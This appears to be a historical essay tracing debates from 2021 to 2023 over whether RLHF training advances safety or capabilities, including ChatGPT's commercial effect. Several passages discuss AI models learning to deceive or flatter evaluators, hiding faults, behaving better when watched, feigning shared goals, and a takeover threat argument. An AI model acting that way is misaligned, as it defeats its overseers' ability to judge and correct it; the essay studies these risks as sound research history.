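Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021), objected that the argument applies equally to human authors. It implies that nearly everything people write to look like good alignment work should be persuasive but wrong, which he thought was only partly true. Wentworth replied that human authors can examine the thinking behind their own proposals, and that an AI could more easily fake reasoning that people would find convincing.

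Christiano accepted that when people check work quickly, fooling them is easier than doing good work. He expected this to reverse once well-informed critics had time to look for flaws. He and Wentworth eventually agreed that their disagreement was about how hard evaluation is. Wentworth thought evaluating proposals was no easier than producing them until the evaluators were almost perfect, and Christiano thought this was obviously wrong.

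The counting argument also assumes that a model picks at random among persuasive texts. Human-feedback training starts with a model that has learned to imitate human writing and so is already far more likely to produce some kinds of text than others. The numbers therefore illustrate Wentworth's worry but don't show how often a real model would deceive anyone.

Leike partly agreed with him. He thought people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones, and he doubted that unaided reviewers could reject every bad one. He was more optimistic about reviewers who had AI assistants to point out flaws. It would be acceptable for them to reject some good proposals by mistake, because a developer can use more computing power to generate others.

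### Marks's reply of 13 April

Wentworth had also claimed that human feedback was "actively harmful to avoiding AI doom". On 13 April, Sam Marks, who described himself as learning about the subject and "definitely not an active researcher", tried to work out why. His best guess was that misaligned models would learn to hide their faults from reviewers, and researchers would then wrongly conclude that alignment was solved or not much of a problem.

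In Marks's reconstruction, the harm comes entirely from false confidence, not from faster AI progress or investment, although Wentworth had worried in 2021 that impressive demonstrations might attract investors. Wentworth returned to the danger of hidden faults in August 2022, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*.

Scott Emmons, an AI researcher, later gave a more exact account of this kind of failure in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). Human-feedback training makes a system's behaviour look as good as possible to someone who may see only part of it. Emmons compared the result with the truly best behaviour and set two conditions for what he called deceptive inflation:

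1. The human overestimates the system's behaviour by more.
2. The behaviour looks better to the human.

Suppose the best possible research assistant does work worth 8 points and admits its doubts, so a reviewer gives it 8. Another assistant does work worth 5 points but leaves out its doubts, and the reviewer gives it 9. The overestimate rises from 0 to 4 and the apparent quality from 8 to 9, so both conditions hold, and training on the reviewer's scores favours the worse assistant.

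In reply to Wentworth, Marks argued that whether a model learns to deceive people is an empirical question. It depends on how hard deception is compared with doing the task properly, how hard the work is to check, and how the model generalises from its training. Marks also expected AI systems to try to deceive people long before they were good at it. People would catch and penalise those early attempts, and the models might then learn to be honest, though he thought it plausible that they wouldn't.

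Marks's other answer was that human feedback might be only one part of a solution. Researchers could use it to train assistants that help people evaluate harder work, or combine it with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to look for signs of deception. Marks acknowledged that in both answers he was assuming the worst case would not happen. He thought human feedback would be "completely useless" if a model developed its own goals during training and only pretended to share its developers' goals.

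Marks's favourite example of accidental deception was the robot hand from OpenAI's 2017 experiments. The team caught and corrected the deception, which fits his hope about early attempts. But researchers can only report the deceptions they notice, so these successes can't show whether more capable models will fool them.

### Christiano's case for faster adoption

On 21 April, Christiano commented under Marks's post that companies were moving rapidly away from "manifestly unaligned" models, meaning systems like GPT-3 that often weren't trying to help. He thought their replacements would still go wrong when human evaluators made mistakes, or when a single bad decision could do so much harm that good average behaviour wasn't enough.

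Christiano welcomed this because it would let researchers move on to the remaining problems. They could build on basic human feedback by using AI assistance to improve human evaluations, and by searching for rare situations in which a model behaves badly and training it on those. He also thought the basic method had a good chance of working well enough to give people, or AI systems, significant extra time to make progress on alignment. If it failed, he thought researchers had a good chance of learning from the failures.

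Of its effect on industry, he wrote, "I think RLHF is being adopted more quickly than it otherwise would," and he counted this among the things that had gone reasonably well. He thought many people in AI laboratories now understood the remaining problems better and were more likely to work on them or to recognise a solution from elsewhere. Christiano defended the research with similar reasoning in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

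Christiano led the 2017 project, and his comment is evidence that, seven months before ChatGPT's release, he believed safety researchers had sped up the adoption of human feedback. He didn't estimate by how much or discuss what it meant for revenue, competition or the pace of AI research.

### Kokotajlo's argument of 22 April

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, supplied the missing part the next day. He worried that human feedback "should basically be thought of as capabilities research". His argument has three premises:

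1. Big companies will eventually use human-feedback training anyway, because their products will embarrass them otherwise.
2. If safety researchers develop and promote it now, they help those companies get products to market sooner.
3. The companies can then spend the time they save on other capabilities research.

This account of a dual-use effect is much more complete than any in the 2021 discussion of Cotra's proposal. It covers products as well as the use of researchers' time, and the effect it describes doesn't require models to gain new abilities. A company whose chatbot insults customers has a commercial reason to fix it, whatever the company thinks about long-term safety.

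Kokotajlo was tentative. He said he was new to the debate and suspected that others had already argued it "to death", which is weak evidence that the idea was familiar in the field before he wrote it down. In a later comment about how human feedback might fail, he said he was "super uncertain about all of this" and hadn't thought about it much. He didn't predict a particular product, date or sum of money.

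The first premise has some support from within the industry, since Anthropic's researchers had just written that they saw little reason to deploy models without alignment training. But Anthropic had a strong interest in safety, so its example can't show how quickly a company without that interest would have acted.

The first premise also limits the harm to the time that companies gain. Suppose a company with 200 researchers would otherwise need 20 of them for a year to develop human-feedback training. Published work saves it up to

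20 / 200 = 0.1 years of its total research effort

or about five weeks. If research progress is proportional to effort, and the company spends all the saved effort on capabilities, the third premise adds about five weeks of progress.

Getting to market sooner could matter more. If Cotra's guess of a year's delay without Christiano also held for products, the company could start earning money a year sooner and spend it on larger models. But the delayed product would have earned similar money a year later, so even if everything that followed depended on that product, it would happen only about a year earlier, and less than that if other things, such as the supply of chips, also slowed progress.

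That limit depends on an early start changing only the timing. An early start could also change which company leads, or set off a race before governments and safety researchers are ready for one. Kokotajlo didn't estimate the delay, so his argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

The advantages Christiano described also came only that much earlier. If the delay is a year, the choice is between an extra year of studying the method's failures and an extra year before more powerful AI.

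Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's view that the method might give researchers more time and that they might learn from its failures. But he was still worried, because he expected very powerful systems to fail differently from existing ones. Both assumed that safety research was speeding up the adoption of human feedback, but they disagreed about whether the speedup was worthwhile.

Marks thought it was. He recalled that ten years earlier people had despaired of writing human values into a reward function, but now they assumed large companies would use something like human feedback. He called Christiano's comment "heartwarming" because it implied that safety researchers had helped accelerate "this safer-looking paradigm".

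One participant in the thread made the related suggestion that safety researchers leave human feedback to the companies, since they had to master it to sell their products, and study the problems it wouldn't solve. The participant immediately added that this wasn't a settled view. This objection is about the best use of scarce researchers and would hold even if work on human feedback had no effect on the pace of AI. Marks agreed with the suggestion as a general rule but thought human feedback might be important enough to justify an exception. He also thought safety researchers might try versions that companies wouldn't, such as training a reward model to make extremely few errors.

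### A literature on failures

A commenter using the name "Not Relevant" doubted that the instructive failures would all come too late. Many animals hide or lie in wait, so simple kinds of deception don't require great intelligence. A chatbot rewarded for sales, for example, has an obvious incentive not to mention a product's faults.

Not Relevant then described how a partnership of Chinese government bodies, universities and companies, led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, might come to take alignment seriously. When its language models didn't do what it wanted, the partnership would try human feedback. The method would work up to a point and then fail in many situations, so the partnership would have to start funding research on those failures. Not Relevant thought it would be valuable to have "a whole literature waiting for them" on everything that goes wrong with human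 feedback.

On this view, Kokotajlo's first premise becomes a reason to do the work. If companies will use the method whatever safety researchers do, somebody should study its weaknesses beforehand.

Kokotajlo partly agreed. In his version of the case, safety researchers who developed the method first would gain prestige and citations, and companies would come to them for advice. The researchers could then warn the companies of the dangers. He said this made a lot of sense to him, but he worried that the effect might be too small to justify the work. The plan relies on companies listening to warnings about a method that is already improving their products, and he gave no evidence on whether they would.

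He also explained why research on existing models might have limited use. A GPT-3 chatbot that misleads customers probably isn't planning anything, so penalising it will probably make it more honest. A system that understood its situation and had its own goals might respond to the same penalty by hiding its intentions better. A more intelligent system might also come to see the world differently and abandon what it had learned. Kokotajlo compared this to a child who goes to church because God wants people to, then stops going after losing their belief in God.

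One commenter replied that milder versions of both problems might appear early enough to study. A chatbot might notice that a customer is disagreeable, conclude that somebody is more likely to inspect the conversation, and behave better than usual. Researchers could see that difference. The commenter thought changes of outlook might already occur in systems that learn a model of the world as they train.

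The value of faster adoption therefore depends partly on whether weak models fail in roughly the way powerful ones will. If they do, companies that adopt human feedback early will learn something useful from it. Otherwise, the early experience could even mislead them, because the penalties would seem to have worked.

### Was InstructGPT more aligned?

Oliver Habryka joined the exchange on 7 May with a much more critical reply to Christiano. He rejected the idea that companies were leaving manifestly unaligned models behind. He wrote that "Instruct-GPT is not more aligned than GPT-3" and described it as more capable at many tasks.

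He also wrote that any AI company could now use human feedback to "trivially train away any surface-level alignment problems" without addressing the underlying ones. He expected that obvious failures would become less likely to be noticed and that models would have strong incentives to learn deception and manipulation. He acknowledged that some of the tasks InstructGPT had improved at might eventually help with alignment.

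Habryka's point fits with Kokotajlo's first premise. Embarrassing behaviour is a commercial problem for a company, but it is also a visible sign that the model isn't under control. If the company can easily remove the behaviour, it removes that sign too and has one less reason to hold back. Habryka did not discuss revenue or investment, or forecast how many people would use such models.

"Trivially" was an exaggeration in 2022 for any company without a large base model and a team of contractors, though the tuning itself needed little computing power.

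When Christiano asked what Habryka meant by "alignment", it turned out that they were applying the word differently. Christiano meant roughly that a system is trying to do what its operator wants. He thought InstructGPT was more aligned by that standard, because it was trying to help in many cases where GPT-3 wasn't. But he added that when InstructGPT was asked to summarise a story, it might be trying to summarise it, or it might be using the request as a clue to what the user wants and acting on that. He didn't think the model was smart enough for the distinction to be consistently meaningful.

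Habryka didn't think InstructGPT met even Christiano's definition. In his view, nobody knew what the model was "trying" to do, if anything. He guessed that it was still mostly trying to write text that resembled its original training data, with a few habits from human feedback added on top. As evidence he pointed to GPT-3, which did better on many tasks if first told that it was Albert Einstein. A model that was already trying to give the best answer shouldn't need this. He also thought that a model that was really trying to help, even on minor tasks, would be much more useful than InstructGPT was.

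He gave a second example from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to stop a language model from writing about people getting injured. Redwood had trained a separate classifier to detect injuries and used it to filter out passages that contained them. The model that wrote the text had no aim of avoiding injuries. Christiano agreed with this description but said it did not affect the project's purpose or its relevance to long-term risk.

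OpenAI's own tests don't settle the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka. By Christiano's definition, InstructGPT's tips on stealing from a shop can count as a success, at least if the person asking is the operator. Habryka cared whether a system's goals matched human values, and by that standard the same answer is a failure. Contractors' ratings show which answers people like, but can't show why the model produced them.

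Christiano thought that training with good oversight would probably produce good behaviour in ordinary situations, because being aligned would help a model do well in training and seemed easy to learn compared with everything else the model had to learn. He thought the results so far supported this, and complained that Habryka had dismissed the argument without engaging with it. Habryka replied that Christiano hadn't presented an argument to engage with. He also objected that a model can become more aligned without being aligned, much as a bridge can become stronger and still be unsafe to cross.

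Both men then conceded some points. Christiano accepted, contrary to his first comment, that bad behaviour could be left over from a model's original training. He usually discouraged people from working on this problem because he expected it to shrink as models improved. He also admitted that his use of the word "aligned" had caused some of the confusion. He cared most about how InstructGPT might resemble a model that wanted to kill people. The two main similarities he saw were that overseers might reward bad outputs and that a bad output might do catastrophic damage before anyone could correct it.

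Habryka said he disagreed less strongly with that version, but he still cared about the word. He thought powerful systems that tried to do what people wanted would be far more useful than ones that merely didn't kill anyone, perhaps because they were very cautious, and he regarded only the helpful kind as a victory. Within months of ChatGPT's release, he and Christiano were arguing again in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, over how many billions of dollars of investment to attribute to ChatGPT.

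## May to November 2022: the months before ChatGPT

In spring 2022, critics were arguing mainly in forum comments that human-feedback training was capabilities research. Over the next few months, one critic of the method made that argument in an academic paper, and OpenAI published its reasons for relying on the method.

### "Users prefer smarter models"

In mid-2022 Dan Hendrycks, who was finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside published a series of posts on an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wanted far more machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and they thought that safety work that also made AI more capable was too risky to spread across a whole field. They called this side effect "capabilities externalities".

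Learning from human preferences was one of Hendrycks and Woodside's examples. Developers usually ask people to compare two attempts at a task, such as two summaries, and then call the results human preferences or values. Hendrycks and Woodside thought the comparisons mostly recorded how well a model had done the task. Companies had collected similar data for years to improve translation, advertising and search. People prefer smarter models, especially when they are rating usefulness, so a model that learns to please them will tend to become smarter. In a later post in the series, Hendrycks called this side effect "obvious".

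Hendrycks and Mazeika made the same argument in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), citing recent language-model papers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote that training on task preferences "can amount to making models more generally intelligent, as users prefer smarter models". This wording comes from a later revision of the June paper, but the posts already contained the argument.

The exact solution for human-feedback training shows how such a gain could arise. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 30% of the time, the reward model gives correct answers one extra point, and β is 0.5. The new share of correct answers is

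0.3 · e² / (0.3 · e² + 0.7) ≈ 0.76

The trained model would appear much more capable on a test, although the old model could already produce all the same correct answers. The gain also depends on judges who can tell right answers from wrong ones.

OpenAI's tests only partly support the claim, because InstructGPT got worse at translation and some reading tasks. The claim is better supported if capability is defined broadly. Hendrycks and Mazeika counted helpfulness and "executing clear instructions" among general capabilities, which makes InstructGPT's main improvement a capability gain almost by definition.

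As an alternative, Hendrycks and Woodside suggested teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure. Learning why friendship matters doesn't make a model better at writing summaries. They also thought these values would hold up better than task preferences if advanced AI made the world unfamiliar. Hendrycks listed several objections to this plan, including that ethics is too unsettled to build into machines and that it would be better to learn what people prefer.

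His plan also gives up the commercial incentive that Leike and Christiano were relying on. A company with no interest in safety will pay for comparisons of summaries because they improve its product, but someone else would have to fund a model of human values that doesn't help with any task.

Hendrycks and Woodside, both critics of human feedback, pointed out that people are more likely to deploy a system they regard as safe, so even safety research that added nothing to a model's abilities could bring dangerous AI sooner. But they judged this "a very small effect" compared with working on capabilities directly, and thought that worrying about it too much would rule out nearly all safety work. Their judgment was about safety research in general, and few others before ChatGPT said anything about the size of the commercial effect.

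### Useful models or smarter ones

Christiano gave one answer to this kind of criticism in August, during an argument about whether language models should have access to the internet. He wrote that "we really want dumber models doing more useful things". He thought that most of the danger came from making models more intelligent, and that developers who held back a model's usefulness would need a more intelligent one to do the same work.

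As a rough illustration, a model's useful work can be treated as its ability multiplied by the share of that ability users can bring out. A model with an ability of 50 does 45 units of useful work if users can bring out 90% of it. If they can bring out only 60%, the developer needs a model with an ability of 75 to do the same work. On this reasoning, making models more useful is itself a safety measure, and a researcher who avoided every gain in usefulness would push developers towards the more dangerous model.

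The conclusion follows only if developers stop at 45 units. A company could build the model with an ability of 75 and bring out 90% of that too, and it has more reason to do so now that each unit of ability is worth more to customers. Christiano replied, in part, that he thought any period when powerful systems existed but nobody had put them to use would be short, and not particularly desirable anyway.

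An online commenter made a similar reply, possibly after ChatGPT's release. The commenter named human feedback as work that makes systems both safer and more useful, and thought that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for "small delays in adoption".

### OpenAI's statement of 24 August

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described human-feedback training as the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models. They saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in this kind of tuning. InstructGPT had needed little computing and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. That labour would cost about $145,000 at the US minimum wage and under $600,000 at four times that wage, which any company with the money to train a model like GPT-3 could afford.

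The three researchers hoped their work would inspire more investment in aligning language models and raise users' expectations about safety. They also wanted every developer of very powerful AI to use the best alignment techniques. In effect, they hoped for faster adoption across the industry. They discussed investment only as spending on alignment, although a company that spends more on tuning its model also gets a better product.

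They also valued evidence from OpenAI's customers, who brought a wide range of tasks that they were "willing to pay money for". Some customers found InstructGPT's writing much less creative than the base models', a drawback of alignment that OpenAI hadn't noticed when it ran the model on public benchmarks.

OpenAI did not expect human feedback alone to be enough to align AI much smarter than people, so its researchers planned to train models to help people judge AI output. In one experiment, a model's written criticism helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. The researchers hoped to eventually hand most alignment research over to AI systems, but existing models weren't capable enough, so the plan depended on more capable ones. They acknowledged that even the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous. They also listed several other limitations, such as too little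 work on interpretability, but did not include faster AI progress or competition between companies.

### An effect that OpenAI hadn't predicted

The next day Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, published a post to correct what he saw as misunderstandings about the company. Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft, but Hilton said the views were his own. He estimated that roughly 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy.

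He thought the release of GPT-3 and OpenAI's API had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around them. He did not think OpenAI had predicted this, though he believed doing so would have been "challenging, but not impossible." He also wrote that OpenAI deployed models partly to fund further research and development and partly to learn about safety.

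Three months before ChatGPT, an OpenAI employee publicly described how a release could set off competition and how sales could pay for more research. He was writing about GPT-3 and deployment in general, and he didn't apply either point to human feedback, even though OpenAI had already made InstructGPT its default model.

One commenter asked whether OpenAI had learned anything from its failure to predict the reaction to GPT-3. The commenter wrote that it would be a bad pattern if people who couldn't say concretely how a release might go wrong therefore saw no reason to hold it back. The commenter thought that people would like only a small share of possible futures, so the sensible default was to expect a large, unpredictable change to do harm. Hilton guessed that, if forced to choose, he would rather OpenAI slowed its capabilities work than sped it up, though he was very unsure.

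### Wentworth's accusation

Wentworth disputed Hilton's figure of 30 alignment researchers. He wrote that "all of the RLHF work is basically capabilities work" and that it made alignment harder, even though people presented it as alignment. He accused those doing the work of paying lip service to safety, and suspected that they were drawn to it by prestige and pay and came up with a safety justification afterwards.

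He was worried about deception, as he had been in April, and he thought the problem applied even to weak models. So he used "capabilities work" to describe what he thought the researchers were really doing. He didn't argue in these comments that human feedback would bring in money or hasten powerful AI.

Christiano objected that many machine-learning researchers thought Wentworth's own research was useless, but that they would be wrong to call it lip service. Wentworth replied that he would change his mind only if someone on the team had worked on human feedback because they believed that AI might well cause human extinction and that human feedback made this less likely.

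The evidence that persuaded him concerned WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had presented in December 2021. WebGPT searched the web to answer questions and supported its answers with quotations, and OpenAI trained it partly on human judgements. Hilton, who had led the project, said he had wanted to explore scalable oversight and truthfulness. Wentworth did not think this was enough, because it didn't show that anyone had weighed the risks or would have stopped if the assessment had been unfavourable.

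Christiano then said the WebGPT team had wondered early on whether the risks were significant. He had told them the case for significant harm was very weak. He believed the project probably wouldn't have gone ahead if anyone had made more convincing arguments against it. Wentworth accepted that this met his standard, apologised and withdrew the charge of lip service, but he still thought human feedback made alignment harder.

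Christiano was reporting from memory. When Kokotajlo asked for details, Christiano couldn't remember which conversations came early and which came later, and he was guessing about how OpenAI would have decided. The surrounding comments are mostly about the danger of letting a model use the internet. So his account is good evidence that the team discussed risks, but it doesn't establish that they discussed the commercial effect of human feedback.

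Wentworth had another argument against the method's benefits. Human feedback reduces the chance of extinction only if it helps in some world where people would otherwise die. He reasoned that if ordinary trial and error is enough to align AI, people would probably have survived anyway. In the worlds that end badly, trial and error fails because nobody can see the problems. But this argument assumes that the trials will happen in time without safety researchers. In some worlds where trial and error works, people might survive only because somebody started early.

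### What was speeding AI up?

Habryka made stronger claims than Wentworth about acceleration. He called InstructGPT "almost fully capabilities research" and WebGPT one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on. He thought OpenAI had done more than any other organisation to shorten timelines over the previous five years. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that its average researcher affected timelines about 10 times as much as one at DeepMind and about 100 times as much as one at most AI research organisations.

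Habryka expected WebGPT to be the sort of thing that could "very drastically increase economical returns from AI". This is the strongest wording found from before ChatGPT about the size of the commercial effect, but it concerned a model that browses the web, and he gave no sum or date. He also described WebGPT as close to commercial application and said that a company called Adept seemed to be following a similar approach. He thought WebGPT was pushing the field towards AI that would be much harder to align. He thought some other work on human feedback had done the same, but with a more reasonable case for a matching benefit to alignment.

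Christiano disagreed about the source of the acceleration and attributed almost all of it to larger models or to "products that generate $ and hype and further investment". WebGPT was neither, and he put its share of the direct risk from OpenAI's work below 0.1%. Habryka found this puzzling because, by his count, the project was using 4–5% of the research staff, or six or seven people on Hilton's numbers. He thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point.

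Christiano then conceded that if he included indirect risks, such as the project helping OpenAI to succeed or raise money, he would move his estimate back towards WebGPT's share of OpenAI's activities. By Habryka's count, that share was at least 40 times higher than 0.1%. So even for someone who considered the research itself almost harmless, most of the possible harm came from its effect on the company's finances.

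Neither man applied this reasoning to InstructGPT, which was already on sale. Christiano described products as one of the two main causes of acceleration, and in April he had said that safety researchers were speeding up the adoption of human feedback. Together, these statements come close to Kokotajlo's market argument, but Christiano didn't connect them in this discussion.

Christiano said that OpenAI had meaningfully accelerated AI, and that this was a significant harm it hadn't adequately considered, even though many safety-focused employees had objected to particular decisions. He also gave a counterargument that had been common at OpenAI in its early days. If AI research slows while chips keep improving, whoever eventually builds powerful AI can scale it up suddenly. Building it earlier, when computing is more expensive, makes later progress more gradual. Christiano thought this benefit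 had been real, and larger than the value of the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed five years earlier. But he thought other downsides of acceleration were larger still, such as leaving the safety community less time to grow.

This exchange probably took place within weeks of Hilton's post, because in it Habryka described the 24 August statement as OpenAI's latest. It is therefore evidence of what both men thought before ChatGPT.

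### Cotra's reasons for the work, and for moving on

In 2022 Cotra published an argument that training powerful AI on human feedback alone would probably lead to AI systems taking control from people. A reader asked why safety researchers still worked on the method, when critics said it taught shallow preferences, left room for deception and so advanced dangerous capabilities.

Cotra gave three reasons for the earlier work:

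1. Human feedback was better than training AI entirely on automatic rewards, such as winning games or predicting text, and hoping that it would become helpful. It therefore seemed good to move the culture of AI laboratories towards human feedback.
2. Debate and similar methods build on human feedback, so researchers needed it to work fairly well before they could test them.
3. Human feedback gave researchers a realistic baseline. To find out whether a new alignment method helps, they have to compare it with something developers would really use.

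She thought many of the researchers, including Christiano, had held these views while agreeing that human feedback alone would probably lead to disaster. In her first reason, she treated influence over the laboratories as a benefit. She didn't address the reader's point about capabilities, although in answering objections to her 2021 proposal she had discussed at length whether such work would attract investment.

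Her advice had since changed. She now guessed that people focused on safety shouldn't spend much more time refining human feedback, for example by getting the same result from fewer comparisons or by running more projects with the basic method just to learn how it behaves. She said most of the practitioners she had talked to agreed. OpenAI's experiments with written criticism were closer to what she wanted because they were a step towards debate. Her second and third reasons also explain the change. Once the method worked well enough to build on and to serve as a baseline, improving it further did less for safety, while a company selling a language model could still profit from every improvement.

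### What people had said in public by 29 November

We have found no forecast of a mass-market assistant from October or November 2022. OpenAI employees who knew of plans for one would have had an obvious reason not to discuss them on a forum. The table lists the main effects that people had publicly connected with human feedback before ChatGPT's release.

| Effect | Who named it |
|---|---|
| Better performance on language tasks, including dialogue | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 |
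| Large job losses | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
| Investment attracted by impressive demonstrations | Cotra and Wentworth, 2021 |
| Models that are easier to use and that customers prefer | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 |
| Products on sale sooner, with time saved for other capabilities research | Kokotajlo, April 2022 |
| Fewer visible failures to warn people of danger | Habryka, May 2022 |
| More generally intelligent models | Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 |
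| Much higher economic returns from AI | Habryka, on WebGPT, 2022 |

No one is known to have publicly predicted before ChatGPT's release that this research would lead to a chatbot for the general public, or that a product trained with human feedback would set off a race between AI companies. No public estimates from before the release have been found of how many people would use such a chatbot, or of how much revenue or investment human feedback would bring in. Hilton's remark about competition referred to GPT-3, and Christiano's remark about hype and investment referred to AI products in general.

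## December 2022 to February 2023: judgements made just after ChatGPT

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Buck Shlegeris complained in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022) that people arguing about human feedback were conflating several questions. Shlegeris worked at Redwood Research, which had tried to stop a language model from writing about injuries. He briefly answered each question, including several about capabilities.

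| Question | Shlegeris's answer |
|---|---|
| Would a developer who wanted powerful AI quickly, and didn't care about alignment, use human feedback? | Quite plausibly |
| Has the work sped up powerful AI by making AI systems easier to sell? | Quite plausibly by a notable amount, which is probably bad |
| Should researchers make the method more efficient? | It probably helps alignment and may boost capabilities, so it is better done privately |
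| Is the method more dangerous than careful prompting? | It is reasonably likely to be safer |
| Would a boycott by safety researchers have stopped companies from making models that only look aligned? | Probably not, because a little human feedback is enough for that |

Shlegeris named ChatGPT as the most obvious case of commercial acceleration, but he thought earlier work might have contributed too. He didn't estimate the size of the effect. He was also less convinced than most LessWrong commenters that faster progress was bad at that point.

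Shlegeris normally advised against funding research to make human-feedback training more efficient, and his advice shows how hard it was to separate the safety benefit of such work from the commercial one. If a few excellent judges could align a powerful model with thousands of comparisons instead of millions, developers could afford much more careful oversight. But the same saving would make every commercial model cheaper to tune.

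### How much did human feedback matter to revenue?

On 25 January 2023, Christiano published a defence of his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He agreed with critics that human feedback makes AI more useful and profitable, but disputed the size of the effect, writing that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder techniques.

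He also gave a general reason to expect safety researchers to have little effect on the pace of AI. They were a small fraction of the field, they weren't trying to speed it up efficiently, and they were joining a crowded effort in which each extra researcher contributes less than the one before.

Habryka replied that he was "very confused" to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He considered human feedback almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so he credited it with most of that success.

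Christiano answered that OpenAI's underlying models had improved significantly since GPT-3. He thought the other important differences had little to do with the training algorithm. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, whereas its earlier models mostly reached people through other developers' software. It had also made ChatGPT much easier to try. Many people didn't know how good language models had become, or even how good GPT-3 had been, so ChatGPT surprised them and went viral. He thought a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

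Commenters were split too. One thought ChatGPT's free and convenient interface explained most of the excitement. Another had run small tests of whether one of OpenAI's earlier models could pass for a person in conversation, and found it unimpressive, but tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and quickly found it much better. That is only one person's impression, but it is a reason to doubt that the interface explained all of the excitement.

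The interface and the training also can't be separated completely. Opening a chatbot to anyone with a web browser is riskier than selling access to developers, because some members of the public will try to make it say something appalling. If human feedback made OpenAI confident enough to take that risk with ChatGPT, the easy access was partly a result of the training.

On 1 February, two months after ChatGPT's release, Reuters reported that UBS analysts estimated it had reached 100 million monthly users in January. Habryka, the critic who had argued most forcefully that OpenAI's work was speeding up AI, responded by raising his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. He said he had given this outcome a decent probability but hadn't expected anything so radical.

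### The argument from efficient companies

Habryka also wrote that he had been telling people for the past two years that human feedback was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks", meaning obstacles that kept companies from selling what their models could already do. The people he argued with disagreed, and he said their judgement of the research depended mainly on this point. They also told him that nobody else was likely to do their work, so the disagreement wasn't about whether others would have done it anyway.

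Habryka remembered having a few of these conversations with Christiano, who had thought it quite unlikely that human feedback would have an effect as big as ChatGPT's. As Habryka recalled, Christiano had reasoned that if the method removed a commercial bottleneck, more researchers interested in capabilities would already be working on it, and since they weren't, it probably didn't. Habryka wanted to call Christiano out on this, but said he might be misremembering the details and suggested checking their old comments.

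Christiano replied by summarising what his position "was and is". He had never thought that human feedback wouldn't happen. He thought doing it early was valuable because it let researchers start on the next problem and steered developers towards a cleaner and more flexible method. "We were doing it before it was a big deal commercially," he wrote, and others would have done it later, when it mattered. This is compatible with Habryka's memory, because someone who thinks a method isn't yet a big deal commercially probably doesn't think it removes an important bottleneck.

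Earlier texts support parts of Habryka's account. Cotra had used the same reasoning about efficient companies in March 2021, and Christiano had argued in November 2021 that developers rarely leave valuable improvements undone for long. Habryka had called InstructGPT capabilities research in 2022 and had expected WebGPT to greatly increase the economic returns from AI. But there is no known public text from before ChatGPT in which Christiano applied the efficiency argument to human feedback, or in which Habryka used the word "bottleneck" about it.

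The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that human feedback removes a major bottleneck. If it does, there is a 50% chance that companies are already visibly working on it, and if it doesn't, a 5% chance. Seeing no such work should then lower the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.18

An 18% chance of a very large effect is still worth worrying about. The argument is strong only if companies almost always notice valuable methods quickly.

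Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 had dismissed training with human feedback as impractical. If those researchers were wrong, companies could have neglected the method because they didn't expect it to work, and their neglect would be weak evidence of how much money it could make.

### Would others have done it anyway?

One critic tried to turn the replaceability argument against Christiano, arguing that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, his work had made no difference and so could hardly have done any good, and that if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for its effect on capabilities. Cotra's 2021 proposal had faced a similar difficulty.

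Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect any work has. The harm from speeding up AI could be real without outweighing the benefits. His reply avoids the critic's all-or-nothing choice, but the argument then depends on how large the harm and the benefits are.

Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected he would have done this or something equally good regardless. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety, and guessed that he would have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

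Both were guessing about what a third person would have done. Christiano had somewhat better evidence on the broader point, because he had talked to many people at OpenAI before starting the project. Based on those conversations, he thought it had never been "remotely plausible" that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on language models.

In the same discussion, people were already misremembering this history. The critic believed that GPT, like human feedback, had started as an alignment strategy, and another commenter tried to explain how. Christiano replied that ordinary researchers working on language at Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, and that Radford's work on GPT at OpenAI had nothing to do with alignment. The commenter checked this and agreed.

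### A slower start and a sharper jump

Christiano thought it would have been unwise for safety researchers to withhold human feedback, even if doing so could have slowed AI down. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. That might keep taxes low, but it also makes each tax do more damage than necessary.

Christiano also expected a delay to make later progress more abrupt. Without human feedback, people would keep underestimating language models as they improved. Once the public realised what the models could do, investment would rise quickly from a lower starting point. He thought it would be much better for the first AI able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because it is harder for a company to suddenly spend ten times as much when the largest training runs already cost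 $10 billion.

He thought most of the useful safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to posing a real risk, because only those systems would show the most important failures. An extra month while AI was still weak was therefore worth less than one later. He expected these effects to cancel out most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding human feedback.

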